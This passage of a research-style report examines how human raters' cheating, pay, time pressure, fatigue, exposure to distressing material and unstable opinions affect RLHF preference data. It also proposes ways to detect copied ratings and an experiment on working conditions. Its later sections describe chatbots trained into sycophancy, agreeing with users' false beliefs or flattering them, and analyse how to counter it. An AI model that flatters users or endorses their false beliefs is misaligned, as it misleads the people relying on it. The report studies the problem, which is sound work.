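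These experiments did not test the effect of steady employment. Someone with a well-paid, reliable project has more reason to avoid being caught guessing than a participant in a ten-minute task, who has no job to protect. Two respondents to Velutharambath and colleagues' survey thought that AI use was less common when researchers offered fair pay, meaningful tasks or enough time. A direct test would randomly assign raters to hourly or per-task pay and to short or long contracts, and have experts recheck their ratings over several months.

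Evidence on time limits comes mostly from workers' complaints. AWU-CWA and TechEquity include time pressure among the problems described in their report on American data workers. Ed Stackhouse, who checked answers from Google's chatbot Bard for Appen, said raters could get two minutes for work that needed 15, according to Fortune's *A.I.'s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it* (2023). He said Appen had illegally dismissed him for speaking up. His complaint about time is at least plausible, because two answers of 400 words each take more than three minutes to read at 240 words a minute, before the rater checks any facts.

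Rushed work can still produce usable data. In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) had people judge images and short texts so quickly that mistakes were unavoidable. They varied the order of the items and combined many people's responses, and often got usable labels about ten times faster than with an ordinary majority vote. This worked because the mistakes were largely random and the tasks were simple, such as spotting a particular object in a picture.

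A rater who has no time to read two answers may choose the longer or more confident one. If many raters use the same shortcut, they will tend to make the same errors, as people who copy one model do, and adding raters will not remove those errors. The developer may also end up with a chatbot that gives long-winded, confident answers.

### Catching cheats without an answer key

The usual signs of AI use help little with ratings. Among the 44 researchers who had seen AI use, the most common clues were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28. But ratings made by clicking contain no writing to judge, and raters who use AI can hide their speed by waiting before they click.

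Statisticians can instead compare raters with each other. Peer prediction is a way of scoring people's answers by how well they match other people's, without knowing which answers are right. Simple agreement is a poor score, since people who copy the same model agree perfectly. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, designed a version that allows for this:

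1. The company asks an AI model to rate the comparisons, and groups together those where it gave the same rating.
2. It checks whether a rater and a colleague gave matching answers to the same comparison. A match adds a point.
3. It checks whether the rater's answer also matches the colleague's answer to a different comparison from the same group. A match here subtracts a point.
4. It repeats this many times and takes the average.

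The method rewards people only for noticing something that the model did not. For example, among comparisons where the model prefers A, honest raters might choose A 70 per cent of the time, and two of them might agree on the same comparison 80 per cent of the time. Their answers on two different comparisons would match 58 per cent of the time by chance, because both often choose A, so their score is 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22. Two people who copy the model always choose A, so they match every time, whether on the same comparison or different ones, and score zero. Two people who flip coins match half the time in both cases and also score zero.

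Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, each rated by two ordinary workers and two experts. They replaced some of the raters with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common rating. When they paired a real worker with a cheat, the method gave the real worker the higher score about 85 per cent of the time on average. Scoring raters by simple agreement did so 65 per cent of the time, and the best older method did so 70 per cent of the time.

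The test treated every original rater as honest, although some may have cheated too. The method works best if the company correctly guesses which model the cheats use. A rater who forms an opinion and then blends it with a model's answer could still escape detection. Zhang and colleagues think catching such raters may require many comparisons with known answers.

Better models could also make the method less useful. If honest raters agreed with the model 95 per cent of the time, their answers to different comparisons would match about 90 per cent of the time by chance. Even raters who agreed with each other perfectly would then score only about 0.1 and would be hard to tell from people who had copied.

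### Honest workers who get accused

In Zhang and colleagues' test, some real workers scored below the average cheat. They may have had unusually hard comparisons, and people with sincere but uncommon tastes would also tend to score badly.

Even a fairly good check for cheating can flag more honest raters than cheats when most raters are honest. Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters cheat, and the check flags 60 of them and 10 per cent of the honest raters. It then flags 150 people, of whom 90 are honest. Requiring stronger evidence before flagging anyone would protect more honest raters but miss more cheats.

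Of the 44 researchers who had seen AI use, 17 rejected the work, 17 blocked workers, seven withheld payment and 13 took no action. Velutharambath and colleagues warn that researchers may be punishing people based on unreliable signals. A contractor who depends on one platform could lose their whole income.

The internal rules that Cox obtained take part of this problem into account. They tell reviewers of contractors' work not to use AI detection tools, because these are unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. But to avoid helping cheats hide, they also tell reviewers not to explain why they suspect someone, which leaves an innocent person with no specific accusation to answer.

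Finishing very quickly is one of the signs these reviewers look for, so vendors that shorten time limits push honest people to behave in a way that looks suspicious. Mercor's contractors, some of whom switched off the monitoring software to appear faster, could be accused of working too fast.

Rechecking an accused rater's work would cost little compared with losing a good rater. Checking 50 comparisons at five minutes each takes about four hours, or $63 at $15 an hour. A careful rater would get about 40 of them right and a guesser about 25, so the recheck would clear most careful raters. It would also clear most people who had copied a good model, because their answers would be at least as accurate as honest ones.

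## Whether stress and unclear opinions bias the ratings

A careful, honest rater can still mislead the developer. They might have chosen the other answer on a less tiring day, or have no real opinion and choose only because the task requires it. A check for cheating won't catch either problem.

### One stable score for each answer

The formula given earlier for predicting a rater's choice is called the Bradley–Terry model, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so scores of 5 and 4 lead to the same prediction as scores of 1 and 0.

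The model treats disagreement as random noise around these scores, so enough ratings should reveal the scores. It does not account for who the rater is or what kind of day they are having.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, add the rater's state, meaning their current mood, attention and self-control. An answer then has a different score in each state:

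P(A over B in state s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A, s) − r(B, s)))

Developers rarely record raters' states, so the reward model learns from a mixture of them. If a fraction f of the ratings come from people under strain, and strain changes the share who prefer A by d, the reward model sees

share preferring A = share among unstrained raters + f × d

Suppose unstrained raters are evenly split between a comforting reply and a practical one. If a fifth of the ratings come from strained people, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply, that reply's share rises from 50 to 53 per cent. The effects of good and bad days can cancel out if they shift ratings in opposite directions. But if strain lasts for months and always shifts ratings the same way, collecting more of them makes the result more precise without removing the bias.

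Training can enlarge this small shift. A 53 per cent share corresponds to a reward model score about 0.12 points higher for the comforting reply. In the idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the odds of that reply by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If only these two replies are possible and the original model gives each half the time, the trained model gives the comforting one 53 per cent of the time when λ is 1 and 77 per cent when λ is 0.1.

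Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that strained raters may favour replies that offer immediate comfort, validate the user's feelings without conditions and delay practical advice. They predict that this preference grows as raters see more distressing material and affects chatbots' replies to grieving or lonely people more than their answers to factual questions.

This is a hypothesis without direct evidence from preference raters. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and the percentages above are only illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose testing public chatbots with 200 prompts, but a company may have made its chatbot warm on purpose, so its replies alone can't establish the cause. Testing the link to exposure would require developers' records of what each rater saw and when. The usual accuracy test could miss the problem because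 it often checks a reward model against more ratings from the same workforce.

### When 10,000 ratings are worth 99

Raters at the same vendor may share instructions, time limits and upsetting material, so their judgements may shift together. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the comforting reply and collects n ratings. If shared conditions create a correlation r between every pair of ratings, the effective number of independent ratings is

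n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of only 0.01 between ratings, 10,000 ratings are equivalent to 10,000 / 100.99, or about 99, independent ones. The margin of error grows from about one percentage point to ten. Buying more ratings from the same source hardly helps, since even a million would be equivalent to slightly less than 100 independent ratings.

Spreading the work across vendors helps much more. If 100 unconnected vendors supplied 100 ratings each, and only ratings from the same vendor were correlated, the effective number of ratings would be about 5,000.

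In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's model, the bias, a shift from 50 to 53 per cent, is the same whether or not raters' states are correlated. Correlation makes the estimate less precise, so the developer has more trouble noticing the shift. Nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters.

Some evidence suggests that shared instructions can shift many people's judgements at once. In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025) asked 2,622 Germans and Americans to act as moderators and judge invented social media posts. Some first read about planned government regulation or a campaign against censorship, while others read a neutral introduction. Both political introductions made the posts seem two to three points less hateful on a 100-point scale.

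### Tired raters

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. On a scale where 100 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance, the students' agreement fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the seventh. Two of them also began to give the same label many times in a row, as if without thinking.

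Speed did not explain the decline in agreement, because the students sped up most between the first and second batches, when their agreement was stable. Longer tweets were not much harder to agree on either. The later batches coincided with tests and deadlines, and the students spread their work over more days. When all three labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, their agreement was 98, compared with 65 when they were more than a day apart. They may have been sitting together when they worked at the same time, which could make the 98 misleading.

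People's accuracy can decline within one session, even on simple tasks. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes people who each labelled 200 images. One was almost perfect for about 120 images and then became much less accurate. Another got worse in the second half but still passed eight of ten attention checks. The researchers chose these people because their accuracy changed, so these cases don't show how common the problem is.

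None of this proves that fatigue biases ratings in a particular direction. Tired raters may make random mistakes, which extra ratings can largely correct.

### Disturbing material

Munzert and colleagues also tested whether seeing hateful posts changes people's opinions. They randomly assigned people to answer questions about free speech either before or after judging eight posts. Those who answered afterwards were about 8 percentage points less likely to agree that others should be able to express deeply offensive opinions.

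Participants also found later posts less hateful than the first one, yet were more likely to want them deleted. They seem to have become less sensitive and stricter at the same time, which makes it hard to predict how raters' exposure to such posts would change a chatbot. The effects were small, but participants saw only eight posts, far fewer than a moderator sees in a normal shift.

Longer exposure to hateful content might affect raters' views of the groups it targets. *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media*, a review that combined eight experiments on this question, found that such content may cause more negative attitudes towards those groups. A safety rater who reads abuse about a minority every day could conceivably come to judge the abuse less harshly, but these experiments did not test that.

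Repetition can also bias judgements of fact. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* reports that moderators judged news headlines they had seen before as more accurate than new ones, whether or not the headlines were true. Prompting them to think about accuracy protected them from this effect, so a vendor could reduce the bias by adding such prompts to the task.

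Research on disgust gives a reason to doubt that feelings from one task distort the next. Psychologists have often tried to make people feel disgusted and then asked them to judge something unrelated. *Moral judgment as information processing* cites a meta-analysis of more than 50 such studies, in which disgust changed moral judgements by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. This effect disappeared after a correction for unpublished results. *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* describes the evidence as unsettled.

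These findings weaken one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's two explanations, that strain from safety labelling carries over into people's ordinary chatbot ratings. They are less relevant to the other, that the distressing material is part of the conversation being rated. Feeling disgust in a short experiment is also very different from months of exposure, which can make moderators ill.

### When people have no settled opinion

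Survey researchers have long known that people will answer questions they have no opinion about. In a 1964 study, Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some of the ratings used in RLHF have the same problem.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked at two public datasets. In one, PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers on a 100-point scale. One person saw the same exchange three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100, though each time the user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. The researchers examined 44 cases where someone had scored identical material at least 15 points apart, and judged that in 25 the person had no real preference. They had selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the proportion is weak evidence about ratings in general.

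In *PluriHarms*, the source of the other dataset, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people on Prolific to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to a chatbot. The scale ran from 0, as harmless as asking about the weather in Seattle, to 100, as harmful as asking how to traffic children. Li and colleagues deliberately included many borderline requests, where they expected people to disagree.

Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests. In 240 of 673 cases, or 36 per cent, the same person scored the two requests at least 15 points apart. But in four of the pairs, one request really was more harmful than the other. In the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29 per cent of the scores differed by more than 15 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version.

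They then used another measure of inconsistency to test whether inconsistent people change the overall verdict. For each person, they compared the variation in scores among requests on the same theme with the variation among randomly chosen requests. The less consistent half rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average than the other half. In simulations with five raters per request, filtering out inconsistent people changed whether the majority judged a request harmful for 18.6 per cent of requests.

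The appendix suggests a smaller effect, where the majority verdict changed for 17 requests when only the more consistent people voted and for 11 when only the less consistent people did. If all 150 requests were included, these are 11 and 7 per cent. Their sum is close to the published figure, so filtering out inconsistent people probably changed only about 11 per cent of the verdicts.

The measure is also questionable because requests on the same theme can differ greatly in harm. A careful rater who gives a mild question about drugs a 20 and a dangerous one a 90 may look inconsistent. Removing such people could make the ratings worse. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

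Their results also can't show whether low pay or stress makes people inconsistent, since neither dataset varied working conditions. Age, education, politics and other personal characteristics explained almost none of the differences between people.

### Clear tasks give steadier ratings

Many RLHF comparisons are easier than judging a borderline request. If one answer gets a date wrong and the other gets it right, a rater hardly needs a settled view of what makes an answer helpful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that ratings are probably stable when one answer is clearly better.

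*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives some direct evidence. Participants chose between chatbot answers to questions they had asked in the past, and ten of them repeated some of the comparisons three days later. They chose the same answer in 34 of 46 cases (74 per cent) where they had found it much better, but in only 17 of 29 (59 per cent) where they had found it slightly better. The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could be due to chance.

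Subject matter also seems to affect how much raters agree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts independently judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports. On a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for complete agreement, their agreement was 0.50 on law and 0.48 on science, but only 0.37 on daily life and 0.35 on the arts. People with firm but different tastes will also disagree about art, so low agreement doesn't prove that the experts' opinions are unstable.

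Developers can measure how stable the ratings are by showing people some comparisons twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of the items. At 5 per cent, this would add about $250 to a $5,000 project. They also recommend an "unsure" option, so that people don't have to invent a preference.

Asking raters the same question twice would not reveal every bias. A rater who is under strain every day may give the same answer both times, and so may one who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting". Clear instructions can fix the misunderstanding of "helpful", but not necessarily the bias from strain.

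### A preference for agreement

Raters can share a bias even when they are rested and well paid. Sharma and colleagues, cited by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views. This preference can make a model sycophantic.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how raters' preferences can make a model more sycophantic. If raters tend to favour replies that agree with a user's false belief, the reward model may learn to score those replies higher than replies that correct the user. The main model then learns to agree more often.

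Biased ratings have less effect on a model that already sticks confidently to the facts. The reward advantage that took the earlier model from 50 to 77 per cent would take a model that agreed with false beliefs 1 per cent of the time to only about 3 per cent.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting points from replies that agree with a false belief, just enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic. Developers could do this without changing raters' working conditions, but they would have to recognise false beliefs reliably.

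Much of this bias would probably remain even if raters had better working conditions. The ChatGPT users whose thumbs-up ratings encouraged flattery were not working under a vendor's time limit.

### An experiment on working conditions

None of these studies changed raters' working conditions and then trained models on the resulting ratings. The earlier experiments on pay measured the quality of people's work but not how it affected a chatbot.

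A better experiment would randomly assign raters to higher or lower pay, shorter or longer shifts, and ordinary or disturbing material. The resulting eight groups would all rate the same comparisons with the same instructions. Each group should include several teams, so that the researchers don't mistake the effect of one bad manager for the effect of low pay.

The researchers would train copies of the same model, one on each group's ratings. They would repeat the training several times because two runs on the same data can produce different models. Rested judges would then compare the models' replies to distressed users, people with false beliefs and people asking routine questions. The judges wouldn't know which group's ratings each model was trained on.

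Detecting a shift from 50 to 53 per cent in the ratings would take about 4,400 independent ratings on each side of a comparison. If each person rated 100 pairs and the ratings from the same person had a correlation of 0.01, the researchers would need about 8,700 ratings from 87 people on each side. Everyone's ratings would count towards the comparisons of pay, hours and exposure, so 174 people could be enough for all three.

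At five minutes per rating and an average of $15 an hour, this would cost about $22,000 in wages. But each person would work for only about a day, which is too short to study lasting strain. Four weeks of work per person would cost roughly $435,000, plus the cost of training the models.

If the models trained by strained raters were consistently more comforting or more inclined to agree, that would be strong evidence of bias. If they were only less accurate, strain would look more like a source of random error. If there were no difference, developers would have little reason to blame raters' conditions for a chatbot's behaviour, though the conditions could still harm the raters.

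Exposing people to disturbing material for research could harm them too, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say such studies need ethical review. Researchers could avoid adding to the harm by recruiting people who already do this work and randomly giving half of them less of the worst material. They could also use a simulation. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* used one that 14 professional moderators said closely resembled their job, although it lacked their usual strict time limits.
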